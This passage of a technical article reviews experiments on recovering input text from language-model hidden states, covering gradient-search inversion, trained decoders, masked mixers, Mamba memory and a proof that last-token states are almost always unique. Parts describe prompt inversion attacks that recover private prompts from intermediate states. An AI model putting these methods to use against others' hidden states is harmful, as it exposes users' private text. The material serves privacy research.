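Twelve blocks are also a larger share of the 7B model, which has 32, than of the 30B model, which has 60. At a similar relative depth, reconstruction recovered two correct tokens through 21 blocks of the 30B model and one through 12 blocks of the 7B model.

The 13B results show how much these numbers depend on chance. After 2,000 steps, the search recovered the full stop through two blocks but not through one. The second block's states can't contain any information about the text that the first block's states lack, so the better result must have come from the search.

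To fit the larger models into memory, Badger stored most of their weights as 8-bit numbers. The same rounded model produced both the target and the search's outputs, so the rounding didn't create a mismatch between them, but strictly speaking the results describe the rounded models. Badger presented the 2023 results under the heading "Big models exhibit accurate input representations". In 2024, citing the same line of work, he was more cautious and called reconstructions from Llama-2 7B and 70B relatively inaccurate for all but the shallowest few layers.

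Training had opposite effects on Llama and GPT-2. For the input "The sky is blue", without a full stop, a search through one block of an untrained 7B model returned "leaf leaf Connect leaf" after 1,500 steps. Another search through one untrained block returned "The ense The blue". Single words were recovered exactly, but "the sky" became "sky sky".

The size of the random starting weights may explain this. In an untrained network as wide as Llama 7B, the usual starting weights make the first attention step's update dozens of times larger than the token's embedding. In an untrained GPT-2, the two are of similar size. The residual connection still adds the embedding unchanged, but in the wider network the embedding is such a small part of the sum that it gives a search little help. After training, these proportions can be completely different.

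### Why L1 and cosine distance disagree

Cosine distance gave Badger worse results than L1 on GPT-2 but often better ones on Llama. Accuracy on Llama 7B fell with depth when using cosine distance. For the input "This is a prompt sentence.", reconstruction through four blocks produced "This is a prompt sentence SU", while reconstruction through twelve produced "Thusieraución prompt Jersey Culture".

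In trained GPT-2, a high cosine similarity between hidden states is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because the states of different tokens can also be very similar. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) finds that a few "rogue" dimensions, coordinates of the hidden state that dominate measures of similarity, are especially sensitive to full stops and the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11, the average cosine similarity between the states of two tokens is above 0.99 when both are in first position and 0.623 when they are elsewhere.

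Suppose the target state is (100, 1) and the guess gives (100, −1). The cosine similarity is 0.9998, although the second coordinate has the wrong sign. The L1 distance is 2, all of it from that coordinate. If the small coordinates identify the token, a search can reach a high cosine similarity and still return the wrong token. This probably contributed to Badger's failure on trained GPT-2, where the search reached a similarity of 0.96 but recovered nonsense, though he matched the first layer and the published averages start at the second. Badger also joined the states at all positions into one long vector before comparing them, so any position with unusually large numbers would count for more than the rest.

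Rogue dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because cosine distance also failed on untrained GPT-2 blocks, where L1 had worked, and random weights shouldn't favor a few coordinates. The speed of the search may matter here. Like the squared distance, cosine distance has a gradient that shrinks as the match improves, so the last part of the search is slow if the learning rate is too low.

Both Badger and *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* attribute cosine distance's advantage on Llama to attention, which compares vectors by their inner products and so depends on their directions. Neither tested this explanation by changing the attention step. The averages in the latter study suggest that no distance is best for every model. When long mental-health questions were reconstructed from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, F1 was about 98 percent with cosine distance and 91 percent with squared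 error. On one set of long coding prompts given to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, squared error recovered 64 percent of the prompts exactly, compared with 45 percent for cosine distance.

### Later tests with averages

The same study measured the effect of depth on 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens, using a 32-layer Llama model. These are its results for the search with changed coordinates and bounded values:

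| Layer | Exact matches (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48 | 83 |
| 16 | 32 | 69 |
| 24 | 27 | 75 |
| 32 | 4 | 56 |

F1 clearly declines with depth, but the decline doesn't directly measure lost information. F1 was higher at layer 24 than at layer 16, even though layer 24 is computed from layer 16 and can't contain more information about the prompt. The search at layer 16 stopped improving after 20,000 steps, while the search at layer 24 improved until 30,000. The researchers suspect the dynamics of the search are responsible, but they haven't found the cause.

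A plain search on embeddings did far worse at layer 16, with an F1 under 8 percent on 200 of the prompts. Its gradients had already reached magnitudes around $10^{12}$ at layer 8, which makes it hard to choose a useful step size.

A search can also fail to recover the input even when the output distance is small. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, ran plain gradient descent on the embeddings of Llama-7B and found that it ended far from the true ones. They attribute this to the many distant inputs that produce similar states, and say that most of these inputs correspond to meaningless text. This fits Badger's result on a trained GPT-2 block, where the search met the yardstick but returned gibberish.

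Qu and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pulls each vector towards the nearest real token embedding, then tested candidate tokens against the recorded states. On airline reviews, this recovered 88.4 percent of the tokens from three quarters of the way through Llama-65B, compared with 22.8 percent for the best earlier method they tried. Badger had recovered two out of five tokens from about a third of the way through a 30B model, so a weak result at that depth doesn't necessarily mean that the hidden states no longer contain the words.

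There is some evidence that larger models are easier to invert. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* reports an F1 of 88 percent on the mental-health questions for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, against 79 percent for Llama-3-8B with the same settings. It suggests that the larger model's wider states may retain more information. But the 8B model's score rose to 91 percent with a lower learning rate and to 95 percent with a different set of coordinates, so tuning the search made more difference than using a model almost nine times as large. Qwen2.5-7B was also easier to invert than Llama-3-8B, even though its states are slightly narrower.

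The effect of training also varies. Badger tested small Llama-style transformers on random samples from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and recovered little or nothing from the last layer before training and somewhat more afterwards. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B share an architecture, but the second was trained to specialize in code. On one set of long coding prompts, the search recovered 13 percent of the texts exactly from the general model and 64 percent from the coding model.

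Exact match exaggerates that difference, because a single wrong token makes the whole prompt count as a failure. The F1 scores were 98.9 percent for the general model and 99.8 percent for the coding model. If each token were recovered independently with those probabilities, a 200-token prompt would be recovered exactly 11 percent of the time from the general model and 67 percent of the time from the coding model.

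## Is more of the input recovered when attention is replaced?

Badger blamed attention for the poor reconstructions from transformers. Attention gives some positions more weight at the expense of others, so he suspected that most of the input gets lost before the last layer. To test this, he replaced attention with a much simpler way of combining positions, left the rest of the layer unchanged and ran the same search. He called the resulting model a masked mixer.

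### One learned weight for each pair of positions

The design comes from the MLP-Mixer, an image model from 2021. Each layer of a masked mixer has one learned number for every pair of positions, which sets how much of the vector at position $j$ goes into the vector at position $i$. In the notation used earlier for a transformer layer, the attention step becomes

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + b_i + \sum_{j=1}^{i} w_{ij}\,\text{norm}(x_j^{l-1})$$

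where norm stands for normalization, $w_{ij}$ is the weight and $b_i$ is a learned constant. The feed-forward part follows as before. The residual connection is still there, as the code in *Masked Mixer Language Models* (2024) shows, so each token's own vector goes forward alongside the mix.

The sum stops at $i$ because a triangular mask sets the weights from all later positions to zero. *Masked Mixer Language Models* gives an example with three tokens, in which the masked weights produce these sums:

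$$y_1 = 2x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_3 = x_1 + 4x_2 + x_3$$

Anyone who knows the weights can undo this step. Halving $y_1$ gives $x_1$, subtracting $x_1$ from $y_2$ gives $x_2$, and $x_3$ follows in the same way. This works whenever the weight on each position's own vector is nonzero. Normalization and the residual connection make a real layer harder to undo, but the mixing loses no information as long as all the outputs are available.

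Unlike attention weights, a mixer's weights can be negative, don't have to sum to one and don't depend on the text, so the weight from position 3 to position 7 is the same whether position 3 holds "sky" or "the". A mixing step with a window of 512 positions has 131,328 weights, however wide the model is, while an attention step in a Llama-style model of width 512 has about a million parameters.

The original MLP-Mixer has two mixing steps with a nonlinear function between them. Badger found that a "flat" mixer with a single step passes more information between positions, and he used that version for most of his later work.

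### The comparison on TinyStories

Badger compared eight-layer masked mixers with eight-layer Llama-style transformers. Both had a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a window of 512. He trained each for 12 hours on one RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card, using the first two million stories in TinyStories. Before, during and after training, he ran the joint search on all the hidden states at the last layer, with random stories as targets.

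The search recovered nearly every token from the untrained mixers, whatever their random weights were. After training, recovery stayed close to perfect for larger mixers and low for the transformers.

Badger also recovered the sentence "Mario, the Idea, versus Mario, the Man" perfectly through a single untrained mixer block with a width of only 32 numbers per token. According to *Masked Mixer Language Models*, a transformer block needs a width above 3,000 for any accurate reconstruction. That can't be a general limit of attention, since some of Badger's searches had recovered "The sky is blue." exactly from an untrained GPT-2 block with a width of 768.

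The starting weights may explain much of the difference between the untrained models. The published mixer code uses the default starting weights of PyTorch, the software library Badger used to build his models. These defaults give the token embeddings a standard deviation of 1 and keep the mixing weights below about 0.044 for a window of 512. At the twelfth position, the first mixing step therefore adds an update less than a tenth the size of the token's own embedding. Even after eight layers, the state is close enough in direction to that embedding that comparing it with all 4,096 embeddings would usually identify the token, without gradient descent.

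An untrained Llama's embeddings, by contrast, normally have a standard deviation of 0.02, and at width 512 a single layer adds updates several times larger than the embedding. The random start of the search also suits the mixer better, because it uses numbers around 1/2, which are well within the range of the mixer's embeddings but 25 standard deviations from a typical number in Llama's. Badger used the transformers without special settings, so these defaults presumably applied. If so, the untrained mixers' near-perfect scores reflect the scale of the embeddings and the residual connection more than the lack of attention.

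Starting weights matter less as training goes on, and the two kinds of model became more alike. On TinyStories, the gap was much smaller after Badger had trained a mixer and a transformer on about ten times as many samples. He found the same using 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-edu, a more varied collection of educational web pages, though there the mixers' accuracy fell when he trained them with longer windows. Badger suggests that some intermediate range of reconstruction accuracy is best for next-token prediction, and that training slowly moves both architectures towards it. The gap would also naturally shrink if it came mainly from the starting weights. The two architectures converged most slowly in the larger models, so in his experiments a model's starting point still determined most of the result.

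### Withholding a token's own state

A token is easiest to recover from the states at its own position, so Badger also tried a harder test. He left the states at the first few positions out of the target and searched for the whole text using the remaining ones. Any trace of the first few tokens in those remaining states must have got there through attention or mixing.

Trained Llama models failed this test. For "The sky is red or blue depending on the time of day.", Badger withheld the first three states after the first block of the 7-billion-parameter model. The search returned "XI Macdet red or blue depending on the time of day.", with every token correct except the three whose states were missing. Larger models didn't help. In these examples, he used the first block and withheld only the first state:

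| Model | Original | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B | This is a prompt sentence | 作 is a prompt sentence |
| Llama 30B | Mario the man versus mario the idea | rell The man versus mario The idea |
| Llama 65B | Mario the man versus Mario the idea | absorF man versus Mario The idea |
| Llama-2 70B | Mario the idea versus the man | Priceww idea versusww man |

When the target included all the states, the 65B model's reconstruction did begin with "Mario". For the 70B model, none of the five highest-ranked tokens at the first position was correct. Switching to cosine distance, alone or combined with L1 distance, made no difference on the 7B model.

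Badger also restricted the vocabulary to the words of one long sentence, which had improved some of the GPT-2 reconstructions. For "The sky is blue", the search returned "size sky is blue". But the long sentence contains only a lower-case "the", so the correct first token may not have been among the options.

Badger concluded that attention in trained models doesn't pass on enough information to identify a token from other positions. The test can't establish this, because withholding a state leaves the search with fewer numbers to match than to adjust. For a text of five tokens, the search on Llama 7B adjusts 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers, but with one state missing it has only 16,384 to match. In general, infinitely many sets of vectors will then match the target perfectly. Very few of these sets, perhaps only one, consist of real token embeddings, but the search doesn't require real embeddings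 while it runs.

A better test that needs little compute would be to keep the other tokens fixed, try each of Llama's 32,000 tokens in the first position, and compare the resulting states with the recorded ones. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that the right token should almost surely be the only match in exact arithmetic.

The same kind of gradient search worked much better on flat mixers. Badger used the "Mario" sentence again, which the mixers' smaller vocabulary splits into "M" and "ario" at the name. With the first state withheld, the search on an untrained one-block mixer of width 256 got only the first token wrong, giving "iario" for "Mario". At width 512, it recovered the whole sentence. Through eight blocks, the search failed on the first token at width 1,024 but succeeded at 2,048.

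Trained mixers still had this ability. Badger recovered the sentence perfectly from the second block of a trained mixer of width 512, with the first three states withheld. When the search went through all eight blocks of a trained mixer of width 1,024, it found the withheld "M" but got two other tokens wrong, even though it had the states at those tokens' positions. The version with two mixing steps in a row had failed even before training, returning "it, but ario" at the start of the sentence.

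The mixer search succeeded even though it also had too few numbers to match. A withheld token has a small effect on the later states, and gradient descent uses this effect to push the guess slightly towards the right embedding. In a wide model, the embeddings of different tokens are nearly perpendicular, so even a slight push can make the right token stand out. This would explain why width mattered so much. It would also fit Badger's results on single untrained transformer blocks, where the search found withheld tokens in about a fifth of the random networks of width 4,096 and more than four fifths of those of width 8,192, though often in the wrong position.

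The mixers probably also had the advantage of more vectors to match. A masked mixer needs a fixed number of positions, so padding follows any short text. The states at the padding positions contain weighted sums of all the tokens before them. Badger mentions ignoring "trailing tokens" in one mixer reconstruction, which suggests that the search used those states too. With a window of 512, they would add about 500 vectors to the target, while the Llama searches in the examples above had between 3 and 10.

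Badger gave an untrained mixer of width 64 two parallel sets of mixing weights, withheld the first ten states at the eighth block, and still recovered the whole sentence. The sentence has little more than a dozen tokens, so only a few of its own states were left, each with just 64 numbers. The padding states probably supplied most of the information the search used, because the result is hard to explain otherwise.

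A fairer comparison for the mixers is a small transformer with the same vocabulary and training data. With the first state withheld, the search returned "pictureario, the Idea, th let fterMarioiMan" from a trained transformer of width 256 and almost nothing but nonsense from one of width 512. The mixers did better here too, but the search on the wider transformer also missed tokens whose own states were available, so its failure on the withheld token isn't good evidence about what attention had passed on.

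Training may also change what mixers pass on. *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (Badger, 2026) found that in some layers of trained mixers, a position gave nearly equal weight to all the positions before it, while in others the weights shrank with distance. A sum with equal weights shows which tokens came earlier but not their order, as in the toy model where ab and ba had the same last-token state. Weights that shrink with distance leave only a faint trace of the first tokens in late states. Both patterns would make a search harder, but neither necessarily makes the final states ambiguous, because a model can combine them over several layers.

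### Removing the residual connection

Badger also tested which part of the attention step carries a token's identity by removing its components one at a time from a trained Llama and repeating the search with all the states available. When he removed only the residual connection around attention, the search could not identify a single token, whatever parts of the model followed.

Removing the residual connection from an untrained Llama 7B made little difference. For "Mario the idea versus Mario the man", the search returned "Mario man the the Mario man idea" with the connection and "Mario man the the versus man idea" without it. This makes sense because the embedding is a small part of the sum in an untrained model this wide.

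The experiment suggests that in a trained Llama, a token's identity reaches the upper layers mainly through the residual connection at its own position. Attention adds information from other positions, but in a form this search can't recover tokens from. This also fits the withheld-state results, because no residual connection runs from one position to another. Badger gives a reason why next-token training would do little to change this: at every prediction, the model can access stored vectors for each earlier token, so it doesn't need to copy the whole text into a later state.

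Attention's output still contains some information about the tokens. The causal mask lets the first position attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1, so without the residual connection the output there is the token's normalized embedding multiplied by two learned matrices. Two tokens are very unlikely to give the same result, so checking all 32,000 tokens should identify the right one. Yet the search didn't recover this token either, which suggests that it failed because of poor conditioning. This argument depends on the mask, which Badger says was missing from some related tests on single attention steps.

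The masked mixer has the same residual connection, so removing it from a trained mixer would be a useful comparison. If the search still recovered the text, that would mean mixing preserves tokens in a form that attention doesn't. If it failed, the mixers' high scores on the full set of states would have come from the residual connection as well.

### Does attention discard most of the input?

Badger claims that with attention, "most information present in the input is necessarily lost". He concedes that the narrow focus of a single attention step needn't carry over to a whole transformer, because a transformer has many heads and layers, but he presents the reconstructions as evidence that it does.

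In both attention and mixing, different inputs can produce the same weighted sum, so one sum alone doesn't determine its inputs. But if all the outputs and the attention weights are known, attention can be undone one position at a time, like the three-token mixer. This requires each position's weight on itself to be positive, which it always is because the softmax that produces the weights never returns exactly zero. It also requires the heads' learned transformations, taken together, to be invertible, as they usually would be.

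Attention is harder to invert by gradient descent than a mixer, whose weights are known in advance. Attention weights depend on the text that the search is trying to find. At the second position, they depend on the unknown second vector, so the equation is nonlinear and may have more than one solution. Attention can also give a token a weight of 0.001, which shrinks its contribution to a thousandth without removing it. Neither difference means that attention necessarily loses most of the input.

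Badger built a mixer that could have helped separate these explanations. Its weights pass through softmax, so they are positive and sum to one, as in attention, but they still don't depend on the text. He reports that it learned much less efficiently. Reconstructions from it would show whether positive weights alone are enough to lower the accuracy.

The models in the main comparison also differed in width. When Badger tracked accuracy during training, the transformer had a width of 256 and the mixer 512. He usually made mixers twice as wide because the two models then need about the same memory to train. Matching memory is a reasonable way to decide which model to train on a given machine, but the extra width favors the mixer in a test of what attention preserves, since width clearly affects reconstruction.

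All the transformers had 32 attention heads, Llama's default. At width 256, this leaves each head only eight numbers to compare two positions. Badger later found this number of heads "much too large" for efficient training on TinyStories. Reducing it to four lowered the loss on held-out stories from 1.91 to 1.71 after the same 12 hours. His later results therefore give reason to think that the transformers used for the reconstructions were poorly configured.

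Badger acknowledges that a different reconstruction method might well give different results. Słowikowski and Majewski did get different results for trained transformers when they recovered short texts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. But they used the states at every position, so their result doesn't measure how much information attention passes from one position to another.

Badger later judged that gradient descent can't accurately invert a single hidden vector, and replaced it with a decoder, a second model trained to turn the last-token state back into text. With the decoder, the two architectures scored much closer together. From 512-token passages, it recovered 5.48 percent of the tokens for a mixer trained on next-token prediction and 5.01 percent for a transformer, even though the mixer was again twice as wide. For the untrained versions, it recovered 4.67 percent from both. These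 scores may be identical because the decoder had mostly learned to guess the most common token. Badger found that the mixer's architecture can store much more of the input when trained specifically to reproduce it, but next-token training does little to encourage this.

Replacing attention doesn't guarantee better retention either. Badger's decoder tests also use an entropy ratio, which is 0 if the decoder does no better than guessing uniformly over the vocabulary and 1 if it predicts every token with certainty. After next-token training, Badger measured 0.36 for a masked mixer and 0.31 for a transformer, but only 0.22 for Mamba, an attention-free model that compresses all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory. The models differ in width and number of layers, so the comparison is rough. *Toeplitz MLP Mixers are Low Complexity, Information-Rich Sequence Models* (2026) uses the same kind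 of decoder test to compare several attention-free designs, and its mixers consistently retained more than Mamba or Hyena, another model without attention.

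## How does accuracy change with the length of the input?

A longer text gives the search more tokens to find, but it may not give the search more data, depending on which hidden states the researcher recorded. If the text has $T$ tokens and each of the model's vectors has $d$ numbers, the search has to find $T \times d$ numbers, one embedding for each position. The full set of hidden states also has $T \times d$ numbers, so there are as many equations as unknowns at any length. The last-token state has $d$ numbers however long the text is. For GPT-2, where $d$ is 768, a search from that state has 768 equations for 3,840 unknowns with a five-token text, and the same 768 equations for 393,216 unknowns with a 512-token text.

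As with the states that Badger withheld, a search with fewer equations than unknowns can match its target perfectly and still find the wrong vectors, even if no two texts share the last-token state. In the earlier toy model with the embeddings 1, 2 and 3 for a, b and c, where the last-token state is the first number plus three times the second, the state of "ca" is 6. The search has to find $x$ and $y$ such that

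$$x + 3y = 6$$

Gradient descent on the squared distance starts from (0, 0), moves along the direction (1, 3), and stops at (0.6, 1.8), where the distance is zero. The nearest tokens are a and b, but the state of "ab" is 7. Running the search longer can't help, because it has already matched the target. Trying all nine two-token texts would identify "ca", and so would using the full set of states, in which the first state is $x$.

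In a real model, the input has $T \times d$ independent directions, but at any given guess, small steps along at most $d$ of them can affect the last-token state. With 512 tokens, at least 99.8 percent of the directions have no immediate effect on the match. The search gets no guidance along these directions, so the result depends largely on the random start.

### What gradient descent recovers

In *Information between tokens*, Badger tried to recover the text "Mario the man versus Mario the idea" from the last token's hidden state after the first block of the trained 65-billion-parameter Llama. The result was "absor verb ForumFOimerwho idea". Only the last token was correct, and it is the one whose embedding the residual connection adds to that state.

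The search can recover part of an input even when it has fewer equations than unknowns. Given the last-token state of one untrained block as wide as Llama-2 70B, it returned "versus census thegg canad Marioárt", which contains "versus", "the" and "Mario" from the input, though not in their original places. The block has 8,192 numbers per vector, so the search had about one equation for every seven unknowns. The width probably helped, as it did with the withheld states.

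In the masked-mixer paper, Badger reports that mixers did much better than transformers when the search used only the last token's state, but that neither architecture gave accurate results for the other positions with a 512-token window. He takes this as a sign that only a limited amount of information can pass between positions. The experiment can't establish such a limit, because the search has fewer equations than unknowns and would be expected to fail even if the state identified the text uniquely.

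The count doesn't explain why accuracy also fell with the context window in Badger's mixers trained on FineWeb-edu, where the search had the full set of states. Each window length had its own trained model, so the decline combines the effect of a longer text with any effect of training with a longer window. Running the search on one model with texts of different lengths would separate the two effects.

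A longer text also makes the search harder. The gradient at the first position adds up contributions from all the states after it, while the gradient at the last position comes from a single state. A learning rate that works well at one end of a long text may therefore work badly at the other. Better searches have handled this problem, and *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* used one to recover long coding prompts.

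### Reading the last-token state with a trained decoder

A trained decoder, such as the one Badger later used in place of gradient descent, doesn't have to solve for free vectors, so the number of equations doesn't limit it in the same way. But its accuracy measures something different from that of a gradient search, because a decoder can fill gaps with likely English words and get some of them right by luck. Gradient descent can't do this because it uses no knowledge of English.

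In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained such a decoder on the last-token state at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. A small network, the adapter, converts the state's 4,096 numbers into as many vectors as the text has tokens. A second copy of Llama receives these vectors in place of token embeddings, followed by a prompt, and writes out the text one token at a time. They trained only the adapter, using 640,000 Wikipedia passages. They trained a separate adapter for each text length and tested it on 1,000 other passages.

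They scored the results with ROUGE, a family of measures of overlap between texts. ROUGE-1 is an F1 score. It counts the tokens that the original and the reconstruction have in common, wherever they stand, as a share of the original (the recall $R$) and of the reconstruction (the precision $P$). With equal weight on both, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighboring tokens. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. If the original is "The sky is blue" and the reconstruction is "blue is The sky", ROUGE-1 is 1, ROUGE-2 is 0.33 and ROUGE-L is 0.5. Token accuracy, which Badger uses, is 0.

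The table gives the results by length. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, rated how well each reconstruction preserved the names and the topic, here on a scale from 0 to 1. For the longest texts, Zhao and colleagues used the smaller Llama-3.2-3B as both the model under study and the decoder.

| Tokens | Llama model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Names | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
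| 16 | 8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 3B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 128 | 3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 256 | 3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

Reconstructions preserve the topic better than the wording. The decoder reconstructed a passage beginning "Rob James may refer to:" as "Mark Jones may refer to:". It also changed a list of submissions to the 37th Academy Awards into a list for the 80th when working from another model's states, and changed the number of films from 18 to 14.

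The number of matching tokens rises with length, even though their share falls. If the reconstruction is as long as the original, a ROUGE-1 of 0.62 means about 5 matching tokens out of 8, and 0.36 means about 23 out of 64. Some of the extra matches are due to chance, because any two long English passages share words like "the" and "of".

Zhao and colleagues tested how much of the score comes from guessing by training an adapter on states paired with unrelated texts. ROUGE-L fell from 0.47 to 0.08, so most of the score at 16 tokens comes from the state. But they ran this control only on short texts, where chance matches are rarest. ROUGE-1 stays at 0.30 at 128 and 256 tokens, and common words could account for much of that, especially since few pairs of tokens match.

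The scores also depend on the decoder. Given the same hidden states from Mistral-7B, another open model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama decoder reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.52, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen decoder reached 0.47. The content of the states therefore can't explain the gap. Badger found a similar mismatch in his 2026 work on memory models, where transformer decoders made poor use of vectors from masked mixers.

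The model matters more than the length of the input. Zhao and colleagues got a ROUGE-1 of 0.64 from 16-token texts at layer 26 of Google's Gemma-7B, higher than Llama's score at half that length. At Gemma's layer 10 the score was only 0.51. The last token's state can gain information with depth as attention brings in more from earlier positions, although the full set of states can't.

### Mamba's fixed-size memory

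Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, measured how much of a text can be recovered from the fixed-size memory that Mamba uses instead of attention. They ran a text through a pretrained Mamba with frozen weights, copied its memory into a second Mamba, and trained the second model to reproduce the text. The two models form an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses the input and a decoder restores it. They trained a separate decoder for each text length, as in *Rep2Text*.

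For the smallest Mamba, with 130 million parameters, the ROUGE score out of 100 fell from 98.6 at 4 tokens to 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. The decoder had far more numbers to read from Mamba than from Llama, so these scores don't show that Mamba retains more. Mamba's memory has 30,720 numbers in each of its 24 layers, or 737,280 in total, while the last-token state of Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072.

That total also makes it unlikely that the memory was full at 256 tokens, although a fixed-size memory must lose information eventually. The embeddings of those tokens contain 196,608 numbers, about a quarter as many as the memory.

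Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors come from the decoder. Part of Mamba's memory stores each layer's inputs from the last four positions, so for a four-token text, the first layer holds a transformed copy of every token's embedding. The score was still 98.6 instead of 100.

They got clearer evidence by feeding Mamba texts of one token repeated a fixed number of times. The decoder nearly always named the right token, but at every length above four it usually kept writing until the 300-token limit. A decoder trained only on eight-token texts could have stopped after eight regardless of what the memory held. Continuing to 300 is a failure of the decoder on unfamiliar input.

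The same problem affects their most striking result, a score of 0.5 on sequences of 256 random numbers, compared with 66.5 on ordinary text. Hossain and colleagues conclude that Mamba is especially prone to forgetting numbers. Ordinary text partly supports this, since reconstructions of news articles of the same length omitted about half the numbers, a higher share than for any other part of speech. But numbers are also hard to guess from context, and long runs of them were very rare in the decoder's training data, so the low score could be due to either Mamba or the decoder.

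Larger Mambas generally did better on long texts, but the 790-million-parameter version beat the 1.4-billion one at 64 and 256 tokens, despite having less memory (the larger model has a third more). The decoder grows along with the encoder in these experiments, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the encoder storing more of the text and how much from the decoder recovering it better.

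### Why longer texts come back less accurately

A longer text can lower the score in three ways. A vector of fixed size has less room for each token, the search or decoding becomes harder, and one wrong token can lead to others.

The first applies to the last-token state and to Mamba's memory, but not to the full set of states, which grows with the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last-token state has 512 numbers per token for an 8-token text and 64 for a 64-token text. Counting bits as for GPT-2, the state is still far from full at 64 tokens. The tokens take roughly 1,090 bits and the state has 65,536 at 16-bit precision, though noise and rounding limit how many of those are usable.

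Work on compressing text into one vector also suggests that these vectors have spare capacity. *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani and Suresh, 2020) used gradient descent to find a vector of 768 numbers that makes an unchanged GPT-2 write out a given sentence. With the vector added at every layer, GPT-2 reproduced 99 percent of the tokens on average. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) used a similar method with larger models, supplying the vector only as an input, and recovered texts of up to 1,568 tokens.

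These experiments prove only that a suitable vector exists. A researcher searched for it using the known text, whereas a model computes its last-token state to predict the next token. The search also has many solutions. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) notes that searches for the same text from different random starts often end at vectors that are far apart.

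An encoder can learn to produce such vectors for texts it has never seen. In *Tiny Transformers Excel at Sentence Compression*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2024) trained autoencoders on 96 million English sentences. The encoder and decoder had one to three layers each, and the encoder compressed each sentence into a single vector. With three layers each and a vector of 768 numbers, token accuracy averaged 97.8 percent per sentence. Weighting each sentence by its length lowered the average to 93.7 percent, because long sentences were reconstructed less accurately.

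The size of the vector wasn't the main constraint even here. Going from one layer to three, while keeping the vector at 768 numbers, raised the average accuracy from 76 to 98 percent and let the autoencoder restore longer inputs almost perfectly. Enlarging the vector to 2,048 numbers then added less than one percentage point.

Badger's mixer autoencoders, which compress 512 tokens into one vector, also improved without a larger vector. Training for 500,000 steps instead of 200,000 lowered the loss from 2.18 to 1.38, which raises the typical probability of the right token from about 11 to 25 percent. A low score on long texts can therefore mean that the encoder or decoder needs more layers or more training. A gradient search with a low score may likewise need more steps or better settings.

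The third cause affects any method that recovers tokens one after another. During training, the decoders for Llama and Mamba saw the correct earlier tokens at every step. In the test they had to continue from their own output, mistakes included. Suppose a decoder gets each token right with probability $p$ as long as everything before it is right, and gets nothing right after its first mistake. The expected share of correct tokens is then

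$$\frac{p + p^2 + \dots + p^T}{T}$$

With $p = 0.99$, the score is 96 percent for 8 tokens, 73 percent for 64 and 36 percent for 256. It falls even though each token is as easy to recover in a long text as in a short one.

Real decoders can recover from a mistake because they can still use the hidden state, but Subramani and Suresh's results come close to this worst case. When they added their vector only to the embeddings, GPT-2 put 44.8 percent of the tokens in the right place. The unbroken correct stretch at the start averaged 44.9 percent of the sentence, so almost nothing was right after the first mistake. Dropped words, which shift all later tokens out of place, don't explain this, because BLEU, a score that also credits matching phrases in the wrong position, was only 44.6.

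Errors spreading from one position to the next can't fully explain why accuracy falls with length. Belcak and Wattenhofer's decoder produces all positions at once, so one wrong output can't cause an error in the next, but its accuracy still falls on long sentences.

The position of the errors could help separate the causes in Mamba. If its memory fades, the earliest tokens should be lost first, whereas if the decoder's earlier mistakes cause later ones, most errors should fall near the end. Hossain and colleagues describe their data inconsistently. They report in the text that the decoder omitted early tokens up to six times as often as late ones, but in the caption of the accompanying plot they report more errors at later positions. Giving the decoder the correct earlier tokens during the test would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from its own mistakes.

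## Can two different inputs give the same hidden state?

Attention, normalization and the residual connection can each turn different vectors into the same one, so a transformer could in principle give two texts the same last-token state. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this almost never happens. They released the proof in October 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. It applies to decoder-only transformers, the kind described so far, in which no position sees later ones. Start such a model from random weights and train it for any finite number of gradient steps. With probability one, every text up to the model's maximum length then has its own last-token state after the final layer:

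$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are token sequences, $r$ is the last-token state, and $\theta_T$ stands for all the model's weights after $T$ training steps.

"With probability one" is slightly weaker than "always". A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly 1/2, although 1/2 is a possible result. Similarly, weights that cause a collision exist, but the probability of drawing them at random is zero.

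### Why so few weights cause a collision

In the toy model, the tokens a, b and c have embeddings 1, 2 and 3, and the last-token state is the first token's embedding plus $w$ times the second's. Earlier, $w = 1$ produced collisions and $w = 3$ didn't. Two different texts collide when the difference between their first embeddings cancels $w$ times the difference between their second embeddings. Each difference is 0, ±1 or ±2, so collisions occur only if $w$ is 0, ±1/2, ±1 or ±2. A $w$ drawn from a bell curve will almost surely equal none of these seven values.

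Nobody can solve the same equation for a network with millions of weights, so the proof takes a less direct route. For two given texts, it considers the squared distance between their states as a function of the weights:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert_2^2$$

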